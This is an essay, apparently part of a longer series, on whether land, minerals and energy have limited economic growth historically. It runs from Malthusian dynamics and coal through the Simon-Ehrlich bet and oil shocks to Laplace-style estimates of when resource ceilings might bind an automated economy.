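Arithmetic also gives reason to doubt that disasters unrelated to crowding could have kept populations level. A population that grows by 1% a year becomes 2.7 times as large in a century, and a disaster every hundred years that killed 63% of people would cancel that growth. If each disaster killed 60% instead, the population would grow about 2,600-fold in 10,000 years. For a population to stay nearly level, as places fill up, disasters must become worse or more frequent, or growth between them must slow.

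So crowding probably regulated forager numbers, but it could have done so through hunger, disease or fighting over territory. The limit may also have changed with time and place. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* starts from the ecological principle that the scarcest resource at any one time regulates population. The evidence that land itself governed growth is stronger for farmers than for foragers.

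### How growth could speed up on fixed land

The model described so far does not explain the rate of technical progress. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer made that rate depend on population. More people have more ideas, and one person's use of an idea does not prevent anyone else from using it. Better technology then supports a larger population, which has still more ideas. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his finding that for most of history the growth rate of world population was roughly proportional to the size of the population.

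Growth of this kind is *hyperbolic*, meaning that the growth rate rises as the population gets larger. If a population starts by growing at 0.1% a year and its growth rate stays proportional to its size, it doubles in 500 years, again in another 250 and again in another 125. Taken literally, the formula makes the population infinite after 1,000 years. Exponential growth at a constant 0.1% a year would multiply it by about 2.7 over the same period.

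Whether the loop accelerates depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Suppose that

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L* / *A*^b,

where *c* is a constant and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If technology is 1% better, keeping up the same rate of progress takes about *b*% more people. On fixed land, with income constant, technology that is 1% better supports about 1/*a*% more people. Progress therefore speeds up if 1/*a* is greater than *b*, which is the same as

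*a* < 1/*b*.

With a land share of 30%, growth accelerates as long as *b* is below 3.3. With the English estimate of 54%, *b* must be below 1.9. If *b* were 3, growth would speed up slightly with the 30% share and slow down with the English one. The limit is lower when production depends more on land because each improvement can then feed fewer additional people, which means fewer new inventors.

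Kremer also compared regions that lost contact with one another at the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago. Those with larger initial populations later had more advanced technology and higher population density, as his theory predicts. But there were only a few such regions, and they differed in more than population. Differences in wild species, which Ashraf and Galor used to predict early farming, are another reason some regions pulled ahead. Ashraf and Galor point out that Kremer assumed the effect of technology on population and did not test whether incomes stayed constant.

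The evidence that growth accelerated over thousands of years is weak. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seemed to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He compared several other datasets, including some based on radiocarbon dates. Most were unreliable, and the best of them was a slightly poor fit for hyperbolic growth. He concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single transition explains the rise at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

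Garfinkel also argued that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if economists use more recent data to estimate one of its key parameters, and that it exaggerates the role of innovation in early growth. In the discussion below his post, he suggested that farming populations grew largely because people cleared more land, spread existing crops and animals, and accumulated capital such as draught animals.

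Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in his reply that the early figures were very noisy, and he showed that the evidence for accelerating growth depends on them. If world population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, which is not credible, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled over the next 1,500 years, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is plausible without any acceleration.

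Christiano still preferred a model of continuous but irregular acceleration. He considered it simpler than a series of separate growth eras, and growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much like continuous acceleration after 1500. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

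If Kremer is right, a growing population gradually loosened the limit that land placed on growth, whereas on Garfinkel's account the limit may have stayed about as tight until something removed it.

### The escape through coal

Productivity growth in England began around 1600, according to Bouscasse and colleagues. It averaged about 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% after 1810. Under the Malthusian formula, if land had remained as important as before, the population could have grown by 3.7% per decade in the earlier period and 9.3% in the later one without a fall in wages. The actual population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, an average of 10.4% per decade. Wages stagnated in the eighteenth century, as population growth offset the gains in productivity, but rose sharply after 1800. Productivity growth alone cannot explain how a much larger population earned higher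 wages from the same land.

After 1760, land rents rose only modestly while population and capital grew very fast. If land's share of income had stayed constant, rents would have risen in step with total output. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore infer that production was coming to depend less on land. They estimate that the output gain from 1% more land fell from 0.54% before industrialisation to 0.29% by 1860. When they assumed that this gain stayed constant, they needed productivity growth of 16% per decade after 1800 to explain the rise in wages.

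With *a* at 0.29 and productivity growth of 5% per decade, population could grow by 17% per decade on fixed land at constant wages, nearly five times the rate before 1800. Faster productivity growth accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the smaller role of land for a factor of almost two.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the steam engine. Before it, people and animals did most mechanical work, and their food and fodder needed land. A coal mine takes up very little land for the energy it supplies. The table shows annual energy use in England and Wales in petajoules. It combines some categories in figures that Bouscasse and colleagues take from the historian E. A. Wrigley.

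| Source of energy | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, animals and firewood | 57.5 | 82.6 | 94.6 | 120.1 |
| Wind and water | 0.8 | 2.4 | 13.8 | 26.1 |
| Coal | 6.9 | 84.0 | 408.7 | 1,689.1 |
| Coal's share of the total | 11% | 50% | 79% | 92% |

Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, but people burned it mainly for heat. Steam engines turned heat into motion, so coal could replace muscles as well as firewood. By 1850, coal supplied 75 times as much energy as firewood had in 1700, and no plausible expansion of woodland could have matched that.

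The rents do not prove that coal was the only cause. Imports of food and cotton would also have reduced demand for English land, although they would have shifted part of the burden to land abroad. Families also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they become richer. Bouscasse and colleagues do not include coal separately in their model, so the case for its importance rests on the timing and the amount of energy it provided. Coal was also a finite stock, and people in Britain soon feared that it would run out.

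In the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the earlier link between income and births reversed, and richer people had fewer children. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that parents invested more in each child because education had become more valuable, and that women had gained more say within marriage. But by their estimates, the escape from low wages did not depend on smaller families. If population had kept responding to income as before, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually have raised wages 18-fold with land's role in production at its 1860 level, and fourfold with that role at its pre-industrial level.

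Falling birth rates broke Kremer's loop, because higher output no longer led to more people and so to more ideas. Machines that could build more machines and do research might restore it.

### Was land mainly a supply of sunlight?

The commenter who raised the Malthusian objection later wondered whether the scarcity of land had mattered mostly because land supplied energy. The commenter suggested that doubling the Earth's area for absorbing sunlight, without adding any valuable materials, might have been almost as good for growth as doubling the whole planet.

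The English figures fit this idea well. In 1560, nearly nine-tenths of energy came from human and animal muscles and firewood. All of that energy began as sunlight that plants had captured that year or over the previous few decades. Coal stores energy from sunlight that plants captured millions of years ago. Once engines could turn that energy into mechanical work, land became much less important to production.

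But land supplied more than energy. It also supplied the water and nutrients that crops need, including phosphorus, which repeated harvests remove from the soil. Doubling the area of sunlit land without adding phosphorus might have fed far fewer than twice as many people. The commenter's suggestion is therefore more convincing for fuel and mechanical work than for food.

If captured sunlight was the main constraint, the long period of slow growth before 1800 shows that a limited flow of energy can hold economic growth to a fraction of a per cent a year. It is much weaker evidence that scarce copper or iron can do the same. Pre-industrial economies used little of these metals, and a shortage of wood for smelting could restrict metal production long before the ore ran out.

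## Have minerals and energy held back growth since 1800?

Coal let British industry grow without more land, but the stock of coal was finite. Industrial economies later came to depend on finite stocks of oil, metals and mineral fertiliser too. None of these materials has set a hard limit on output, but shortages may have slowed growth for decades or cut output for a few years. Resources that were forecast to run out are a useful place to look for such effects, because forecasters picked ones that seemed especially hard to replace.

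### Coal and nitrogen

The English economist William Stanley Jevons warned in *The Coal Question* (1865) that Britain would eventually run short of coal and lose its economic lead. As Crawford recounts in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, a pro-growth history of such warnings, Jevons compared coal output, mine depth and extraction costs with the growth of population and industry. He saw no adequate substitute for coal and no prospect of importing enough fuel.

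Jevons also did not expect better engines to help, for a reason economists now call the Jevons paradox. If a new engine does the same work with half the coal, power becomes cheaper and people use more of it. If they use more than twice as much, total coal consumption rises.

British coal output did peak, in 1913, but the reserves never ran out. Crawford attributes the decline to a shift to oil and gas, which helped make Britain a net exporter of energy in the 1980s. That cannot be the whole explanation, because North Sea gas arrived half a century after the peak. The cost of working deeper and thinner seams probably played a part. At most, scarce coal slowed an economy that kept growing. Oil was slow to replace coal. Drillers had struck oil in Pennsylvania six years before Jevons wrote, but oil did not overtake coal as the world's largest source of energy until the 1960s.

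In 1898, the chemist William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that demand for wheat would outgrow supply by about 1931, even if farmers ploughed all the suitable land. Farmers could raise yields only with more nitrogen fertiliser, and Chile's nitrate deposits would not last long at the rate required. Crookes urged chemists to find a way to make fertiliser from air, which is almost four-fifths nitrogen.

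Fritz Haber made ammonia from atmospheric nitrogen in 1909, and Carl Bosch had a factory producing it by 1913. Synthetic nitrogen now helps grow the food of nearly half the world's people. The shortage never arrived, partly because chemists solved the problem Crookes had set them. Without their process, the supply of nitrogen might have limited the rate of food production. Ammonia plants also use a lot of fuel, so the solution shifted part of the demand from a scarce mineral to coal and gas.

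Other warnings underestimated how much remained underground. According to Crawford, the US Geological Survey predicted year after year from 1909 that American oil output would reach zero by about 1935. Bosch spent enormous sums on making petrol from coal because he expected a shortage. Drillers then found huge fields in Oklahoma, Texas and the Middle East.

### *The Limits to Growth*

For the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Dennis Meadows built a computer model of population, farming, industry, natural resources and pollution. The team expected that, if existing trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years and then suffer a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity.

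Each remedy the team tried led to another limit. When they assumed more resources, pollution caused the collapse, and when they assumed pollution was under control, farmland ran short. The modeled world avoided collapse only if population and industry stopped growing and people put great effort into efficiency and pollution control.

These results depended on the team's choice to model a technological improvement as a single step, such as a one-off rise in crop yields, while demand kept growing exponentially. Such a step can only delay a shortage. If use of a resource grows by 4% a year, doubling the stock delays its exhaustion by less than 18 years.

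Continuous progress can reverse the conclusion, as Nordhaus (1992) showed in *Lethal Model 2*, his review of the model and its 1992 update. He used a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour's share is 60%, capital's is 20%, and land and exhaustible resources have 10% each. Suppose population grows by 1% a year while people reduce their use of exhaustible resources by 0.5% a year. To keep output per person from falling, technology must then improve each year by

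(0.2 × 1%) + (0.1 × 0.5%) = 0.25%.

The first term is the loss from sharing land and resources among more people, and the second is the loss from using up the resources. In rich countries, technology historically improved by 1% to 2% a year, several times the required rate.

Nordhaus also objected that Meadows's team had not estimated their equations statistically and had not let producers replace scarce inputs with abundant ones. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker had made a related objection in the *Washington Post* on the day the report came out, complaining that the results were very sensitive to assumptions about highly uncertain relationships (quoted in Resources for the Future's *Limits to the Growth Debate*).

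The team's starting figure for oil, 455 billion barrels, was also too low. *The Origins of Resource Pessimism and its Consequences* (Lynch 2019), a paper from an energy-research foundation with some private-sector funding, traces the figure to proved reserves, which include only the oil that companies have already found and can profitably extract. Estimates of all recoverable oil were about four times as high.

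None of this proves that growth can continue. Nordhaus wrote that prices can signal that an essential resource is running short but cannot prevent the shortage. He concluded that only evidence about substitution and technical progress could settle the argument.

Some of the predictions are now old enough to check. In the main scenario of the 1992 update, food production per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades, while industrial output per person peaked around 2010. Neither decline has happened. Crawford notes that cereal yields have doubled since 1972. The original team thought population was unlikely to rise much above 8 billion without a higher death rate, but it passed 8 billion in 2022 with a death rate about 40% lower than in 1972.

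Other comparisons have been more favourable. An encyclopedia article on *The Limits to Growth* cites Hall and Day, who found the model's values for 2008 very close to the actual data. It also cites a 2008 study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that compared the model with 30 years of data and found a good match. But in the original scenario, most of the collapse comes later in the twenty-first century, so these studies mainly tested the model's period of growth and provide little evidence about whether a collapse will follow.

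### How large was the average drag?

Nordhaus then estimated how much scarcity would slow growth between 1980 and 2050. For each resource, he compared an economy with unlimited supplies at current prices to one in which costs rose as people used up the best sources. He made similar estimates for the costs of pollution.

| Source of drag | Reduction in annual growth (percentage points) | Reduction in output by 2050 |
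|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 | 10.3% |
| Other minerals | 0.029 | 2.0% |
| Land | 0.052 | 3.6% |
| Greenhouse warming | 0.029 | 2.0% |
| Local pollution | 0.044 | 3.0% |
| Total | 0.309 | 19.4% |

The total drag would reduce growth in output per person from 1.6% to 1.29% a year. Energy accounts for half of the drag, and minerals such as copper and zinc for less than a tenth. Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative. They are projections from models, so they do not measure how much scarcity had already slowed growth.

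Estimates for earlier periods are no larger. The economist Edward Denison calculated that limited land slowed American growth by 0.05 percentage points a year between 1929 and 1957. After 1973, annual American productivity growth fell by 1.5 percentage points, and Nordhaus cites studies that attribute about a quarter of a point of that fall to depletion. Those studies counted the cost of controlling pollution as part of depletion, so the share due to scarce oil and minerals was smaller.

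The oil industry shows how mining's small share of the economy kept the total low. In American oil and gas production, output per hour of work fell by 9.3% a year between 1973 and 1982. But mining of every kind, including oil and gas, made up less than 3% of the American economy. Even if productivity had fallen that fast across all mining, the direct loss would have been less than 0.3% of output a year.

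Spending on resources was also low. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, calculate that spending on coal, oil and gas was roughly 1% to 5% of American output from 1949 to about 2010, with no obvious long-run trend. By comparison, about half of all income in pre-industrial England went to land.

World figures for 2011, a year of high prices, are similar. Jacks (2018), in *From boom to bust*, values that year's production of coal, oil and gas at $4.2 trillion, or between 5% and 6% of world GDP. Minerals and all metals except steel came to about $1 trillion, or 1.3%.

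### The Simon-Ehrlich bet

A resource should become more expensive as it becomes scarcer. In 1980, the economist Julian Simon challenged Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, to bet on whether raw materials would become more expensive, and let him choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten over ten years. If their prices rose after inflation, Simon would pay him the increase, and if they fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon the decrease (Kirchner 2025, *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*). By 1990, all five prices had fallen, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque.

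Simon would have lost the bet in most other decades. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated it for every possible starting year since 1900 and found that he would have won 38.4% of the time. The decade starting in 1980 was one of the 15 worst for anyone betting on higher prices, and the decade starting in 1998 was the best. An earlier version of the study, cited in HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, found that Ehrlich's side would have gained an average of 10.5% over ten years, or about 1% a year. In a calculation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon wins for eight of the ten starting years in the 1980s, but Ehrlich wins for six of the ten in the 1990s.

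Starting dates matter this much because commodity prices move in long cycles. Jacks links the cycles to periods when countries industrialise and build cities. Demand then rises faster than producers can expand mines and wells, and prices may stay above trend for decades. High prices encourage exploration and new technology, so supply eventually catches up and prices fall to the trend or below it. One cycle ran from about 1965 to 1996, and the bet covered part of its decline. A bet starting in 1998 would have covered the next boom, as China industrialised.

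During such a boom, mining capacity limits how fast the supply of materials can grow. World output kept growing through these booms, so the limit never stopped growth. But price averages over a century cannot show how much faster output would have grown with more mines.

The outcome of even a very long bet depends on when it starts. Kirchner compares 2024 prices with prices in earlier years. Among the metals in the bet, only copper and chromium had become more expensive since 1980, which favours Simon. Since 1900, only copper and nickel had become cheaper, which favours Ehrlich. But Simon would have been clearly ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900.

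The answer also depends on how the commodities are weighted. Jacks weighted 40 commodities by the value of their production in 1975 and found that real prices rose by 34% between 1950 and 2015. His 2024 update puts the rise at 47% by 2023, or 0.53% a year. An earlier version used production values from 2011, which give more weight to the goods whose prices had risen most. With those weights, prices had risen by 192% since 1950, according to *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end*.

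Between 1950 and 2015, the long-run price trend rose by 152% for oil and 7% for copper, but fell by 57% for aluminium and 77% for wheat. Copper stayed affordable even though miners had used up the best ore. Crawford reports that producing a tonne of copper takes 16 times as much rock as in 1900, but that extraction has become about 16 times as efficient. That is an improvement of nearly 3% a year for a century.

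Nordhaus compared resource prices with wages instead of consumer prices and found a large decline. Between 1880 and 1970, oil and coal became at least five times cheaper relative to American manufacturing wages. The decline then stopped. This is consistent with Jacks's result because wages rose faster than consumer prices, so an hour's work could buy more of a material even when its price rose relative to other goods.

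The price rise Jacks found would have done little to slow growth. The 40 commodities he studied, which include food, were worth about 12% of world GDP in 2011. If their prices rise by 0.53% a year, buying the same quantities costs an extra 0.06% of income each year.

### What happens when supply falls suddenly?

People had decades to adapt to those price trends. When supply falls within months, they mostly have to use the buildings and machines they already have. Hassler and colleagues estimate that, within a year, the elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and other inputs is only about 0.005 to 0.05. They infer this from spending on fossil fuel, which rose and fell almost in step with its price because people barely changed how much they used.

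The table shows what a low elasticity would mean for an economy that spends 5% of its income on energy. It uses the constant-elasticity function from earlier and assumes nothing else changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if energy supply falls by 5% | By 10% | By 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 7.5% |

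The elasticity hardly matters for a small cut, but for a cut of 20%, the loss is about seven times as large with an elasticity of 0.05 as in the Cobb-Douglas case. A country can therefore spend little on energy, grow steadily for decades and still be vulnerable to a large interruption.

In late 1973, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped exports to the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. American GDP fell by about 3% by early 1975. Economists disagree about how much of that loss the oil shortage caused, and some blame monetary policy more. Baqaee and Farhi estimate a much smaller loss from the oil shocks of the 1970s, but their estimate covers only the direct effect on production. Growth resumed in 1975 although oil remained expensive, so the shortage caused a temporary loss and probably slowed growth somewhat afterwards.

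Germany faced a larger interruption in 2022. Russia had supplied about 55% of its natural gas before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March, a group of economists including Baqaee estimated that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by between 0.5% and 3%. In April, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, published a severe scenario with GDP about 5% below its earlier forecast, and some industrial leaders predicted much worse. Russia reduced deliveries from June and had stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany by September. German GDP still grew in 2022, and it fell by less than 1% in 2023.

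Importers replaced part of the lost gas with supplies from Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium. Households and companies used about 14% less gas in 2022 than their average over the previous four years. Making ammonia requires large amounts of gas, so chemical companies made less and imported more. A country can therefore import a factory's product even if the factory itself has almost no substitute for gas.

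The lower forecasts were closer to the outcome, although this was not a clean test. The gas stopped months later than the forecasters had assumed, the winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to support households and companies. Energy-intensive industries cut production sharply. Germany could also buy gas and ammonia from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do.

### How long did it take to save energy?

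Over longer periods, engineers can design machines that need less fuel, and consumers can switch to products that take less energy to make. Hassler and colleagues estimate that the efficiency with which Americans used fossil energy rose by only 0.1% a year between 1949 and 1973, but by about 2.5% a year after the first oil shock. In the version of their study published in 2021, they conclude that fossil energy is very hard to replace in the short run but significantly easier in the long run.

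In their model, the difference comes from what companies research. When energy is expensive, companies do more research on saving it and less on making labour and machinery more productive. This shift keeps energy's share of income from eventually approaching 100%. The share instead settles at about 7% in their main estimate and 14% in an alternative. Consumption keeps growing by about 1.9% a year in the main estimate. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), by the same economists, models the whole world and also has fairly stable shares in the long run.

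But research into saving energy can displace research that makes labour and capital more productive, and spending on fuel does not reflect that loss. In their main estimates, raising the growth of energy efficiency from 0.1% to 2.5% a year lowers the growth of efficiency in labour and capital by about 0.17 percentage points. Output growth falls by about a quarter of a percentage point once the machinery that a poorer economy would not build is included. Productivity growth in the rest of the American economy slowed when energy saving sped up, as the model implies, although the slowdown may have had other causes. The estimate also assumes that the total amount of research is fixed.

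Shortages of minerals and energy since 1800 seem to have lowered average growth by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point a year. People have usually had decades to adapt, and over that time efficiency gains can offset most of the extra demand for energy. If energy efficiency rises by 2.5% a year, it doubles in about 28 years, while an economy growing by 3% a year slightly more than doubles. The sharpest losses came when supply fell faster than people could adapt.

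## What does a long record of growth without a ceiling prove?

Scarce land kept growth very slow before 1800, and scarce minerals and energy have slowed it a little since, but none of them has capped world output. Davidson and Hadshar take this as a reason to doubt that resources will cap an automated economy. The forum commenter objected that this argument would work equally well against any limit.

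The objection is that continued growth in world output shows only that nothing has capped it yet. That would be just as true if the ceiling were a thousand times today's output or if the economy were going to reach it tomorrow. In the earlier example of a hard ceiling, output grew by 4% a year for 35 years and then stopped for good. In any of those years, an economist could have written that resources had never capped growth.

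### Which ceilings does the record rule out?

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it was more likely to turn up under that hypothesis. Suppose someone in the distant past considered four possibilities equally likely: that the ceiling on world output was a tenth of today's level, twice today's level, or a thousand times today's level, or that there was no ceiling. Growth to today's level rules out the lowest ceiling. The other three possibilities all allowed that growth, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. The probability of each rises from a quarter to a third, including that of a ceiling at only twice today's output.

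The record is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that the economy would have hit a ceiling by now, but it gives hardly any reason to doubt that a higher ceiling exists.

We can learn more from the record if the economy would slow down before it reached the ceiling. In the constant-elasticity economy with an elasticity of 0.5, the resource's share of income always equals output divided by the ceiling, so a share below 5% would rule out any ceiling lower than 20 times present output. But under fixed proportions, a low share would not rule out any ceiling.

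A long record of growth may also suggest that ceilings are rare. A driver who has met no traffic lights for 50 miles has some reason to expect none in the next mile, provided the road ahead resembles the road behind. Similarly, if limits to growth occur at unknown intervals, an economy's 30,000-fold growth without reaching one is some evidence that they are far apart.

The same reasoning applies to limits on the rate of growth, which matter more for a forecast of very fast growth. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, combined population figures with estimates of income per person to construct a history of world output. Output never grows faster than about 6% a year between consecutive dates in his table. A resource limit that capped growth at 10% a year could have existed all along without slowing the world economy.

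Single countries have grown faster. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, according to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of arguments for and against very fast growth. But China could buy materials from the rest of the world. An economy that doubles every year grows by 100% a year, far faster than any large country has grown.

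### What the world total hides

World output is a sum across regions, so one region can stop growing without visibly affecting the total if others continue. Regions that keep growing also make up an increasing share of the total, so the record of world output is weighted towards places that escaped their limits.

ACOUP makes a similar distinction. World population kept rising, and improvements that let the land support more people came, on balance, somewhat faster than societies used up the extra room. But particular regions came under pressure as they filled up. Wages there fell before great plagues, and some of those regions may have been close to a ceiling before the plagues arrived.

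Even world output may have stalled for a time. In De Long's preferred series, output was no higher in AD 400 than in AD 1, and it fell by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300. He inferred early incomes from the speed of population growth, so these figures are not independent evidence about output. When he assumed that income per person was constant before 1500, output rose slightly after AD 1 and was level from 1200 to 1300. A writer in AD 400 might still have wrongly concluded that something had capped output centuries earlier.

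Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is a well-studied place that may have reached a ceiling. It covers 164 square kilometres and has poor soil, and its people could not import food because the nearest inhabited island is more than 2,000 kilometres away. According to a well-known account, they cut down the island's palms, outgrew what the land could feed, and suffered a collapse before Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century.

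*Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* supports a version of this account. It uses climate and palm cover as stand-ins for the number of people the island could support and finds that a simple model based on them fits the population's history quite well. That history includes declines that affected several generations, which the study classes as collapses.

Other researchers see no collapse. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* attributes the apparent ups and downs in the radiocarbon dates to sampling and calibration error. It compares four explanations of the island's population history and does not establish which is right, but under all of them the population follows an S-shaped curve that flattens towards a maximum, with no crash before European contact. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European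 contact with the Americas* reconstructs population size from the DNA of 15 islanders. It finds a low point about 800 years before they were born and then a steady increase, with no sign of a collapse in the 1600s.

In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) argue that Easter Island never had enough people for a large crash. The islanders grew much of their food in gardens covered with broken rock, which kept the soil moist and added nutrients. Using satellite images, Davis and colleagues found only 0.76 square kilometres of these gardens, whereas an earlier survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1. They conclude that the island could support about 3,000 people, roughly the number early European visitors reported, rather than the 17,000 or so others had suggested.

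However, their calculation converts gardens into people using an area of 760 hectares (7.6 square kilometres), ten times the area they report finding. With the smaller area, the gardens would have fed at most about 390 people instead of 3,900. The visitors' reports support the figure of 3,000 better than the gardens do.

The dispute over Rapa Nui is mainly about whether its population overshot the island's capacity and crashed, or grew towards that capacity and levelled off. Neither outcome would be visible in the record of world population. If 3,000 people lived there in 1600, they were about one in 180,000 of the world's population. A fall from 17,000 to 3,000 would have reduced the world total by less than 0.003%.

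A small island with no trade had far fewer ways to escape a shortage than the modern world has, so its history is weak evidence about how likely a world ceiling is. But the island shares an important limit with the world as a whole, which is that neither can import from anywhere else. Many regions escaped their own limits by trading or by settling new land.

### Who has to explain what?

Davidson conceded in the forum discussion that his argument might be fully general. But after such a long history of growth, he thought it was up to sceptics to explain why a bottleneck would appear during explosive growth (30% a year or more) and not before. He also doubted that one would appear because the extra labour and capital behind faster growth could gather more resources.

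The objection doesn't apply to that reason, because the reason could be false even though growth has continued so far. It is a claim about how supply responds when an economy expands, and unlike a fully general argument, it applies to some resources and not to others. For example, robots can dig more copper, but no number of robots can increase the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The historical evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Before 1800, farmland did not keep up with the number of people available to clear it. Since then, copper has stayed affordable even though the ore has become poorer. The mechanism works if doubling labour and capital can roughly double the supply of a resource in the time available, and that has to be checked for each resource.

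The argument about who must explain is less persuasive, because a sceptic can use it against Davidson. World output has never grown much faster than 6% a year, so the sceptic could say that Davidson must explain why whatever has limited growth until now will stop doing so.

Davidson answers that investment could not increase the number of workers but can increase the number of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu report that standard growth models predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. But this answer relies on a model of the economy, not on the unbroken record of growth. The sceptic can use the same model with a scarce resource in place of scarce labour. Davidson and the sceptic both predict a departure from past experience, so neither can use that experience to refute the other.

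Davidson makes a stronger point in asking sceptics to be specific. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop output from growing, but say the question is whether it does so soon enough to prevent explosive growth. They complain that many people who appeal to physical limits or fixed factors never calculate how much growth those limits would allow. Without such an estimate, the claim that a ceiling exists is almost as hard to test as the claim that there has never been one.

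### Counting growth in orders of magnitude

The commenter replied that Davidson's main omission was not quantifying the evidence. The commenter estimated that output has grown by four to five orders of magnitude in the past 10,000 years, with a bit more than half of that since the Industrial Revolution. A resource bottleneck within the next order of magnitude of growth would therefore be surprising. One within the next three would be less likely than not, but not particularly surprising.

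De Long's figures agree with the count. They show growth of 5.0 orders of magnitude between 10,000 BC and 2000, of which 2.5 came after 1750. His preferred series includes a fourfold increase since 1800 to reflect the value of new kinds of goods. Without that adjustment, the figures are 4.4 and 1.9.

The commenter did not use a formula, but a simple rule gives similar answers. If output has already grown by *n* orders of magnitude without meeting a cap, the chance that it will grow by another *k* without meeting one is

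*n* / (*n* + *k*).

The chance of a cap within those *k* orders of magnitude is then *k*/(*n* + *k*). If *n* is 4.5, the chance is 18% for the next order of magnitude and 40% for the next three. The table shows how the results change with the starting date. The figure for one million BC comes from De Long's preferred series.

| Start of the record | Orders of magnitude so far | Chance of a cap within 1 more | Within 3 more | Within 9 more |
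|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million BC | 6.6 | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| 10,000 BC | 4.5 | 18% | 40% | 67% |
| Industrial Revolution | 2.5 | 29% | 55% | 78% |

No starting date is obviously correct. Growth before 1750 used little coal, oil or metal, so it provides little evidence about whether those will run short. The bottom row is probably the most relevant for minerals and energy, and it implies that a cap within three orders of magnitude is slightly more likely than not.

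The rule is a version of one that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how often it has risen before. Under Laplace's rule, an event that has occurred *S* times in *T* trials has a chance of (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2) of occurring in the next trial.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is a single trial, the chance of another decade without one is 67%. If each year is a trial, the chance is 52%, and as the trials get shorter it approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using the limit. After a period *T* without the event, the chance of a further period *t* without it is

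1 / (1 + *t*/*T*) = *T* / (*T* + *t*).

This is the same rule applied to time instead of orders of magnitude. Under this rule, a run of growth has a 50% chance of at least doubling its current length, whatever the units.

### Years or output?

Sevilla and Erdil's correction gives the same result whether a forecaster counts days or decades. But it doesn't settle whether the forecaster should measure the record in time at all, and for an automated economy the result depends on that choice.

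The estimated chance that growth will meet a cap in the next 30 years depends on whether the record is measured in years or in output. The record is 10,000 years long, so measured in years, the chance is 30/10,030, or 0.3%. But if output doubled every year, it would grow by nine orders of magnitude in those 30 years. Output grew by 4.5 orders of magnitude over the same record, so measured in output, the same formula gives a chance of 9/13.5, or 67%, which is more than 200 times as high.

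The same difficulty arises in other forecasts. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson used a modified Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence by 2036, given that nobody had by the end of 2020. He defined this as software that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. His central assumptions gave 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted computing power. The last two were higher mainly because he expected research and computing to expand rapidly.

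*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), a speculative paper on how long humanity will last, applies similar reasoning to births. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so the reasoning gives an even chance that no more than another 117 billion will be. At today's rate of 134 million births a year, that would take about 870 years. Counting the roughly 300,000 years that modern humans have existed, instead of births, would give an even chance that humanity lasts no more than another 300,000 years.

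Some historical evidence supports counting output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described economic history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred version, the hunting era lasted about two million years and the farming era less than 7,000, yet output doubled about nine times in the first and about eight times in the second. This fits the idea that major economic changes depend more on the size of the economy than on the passage of time.

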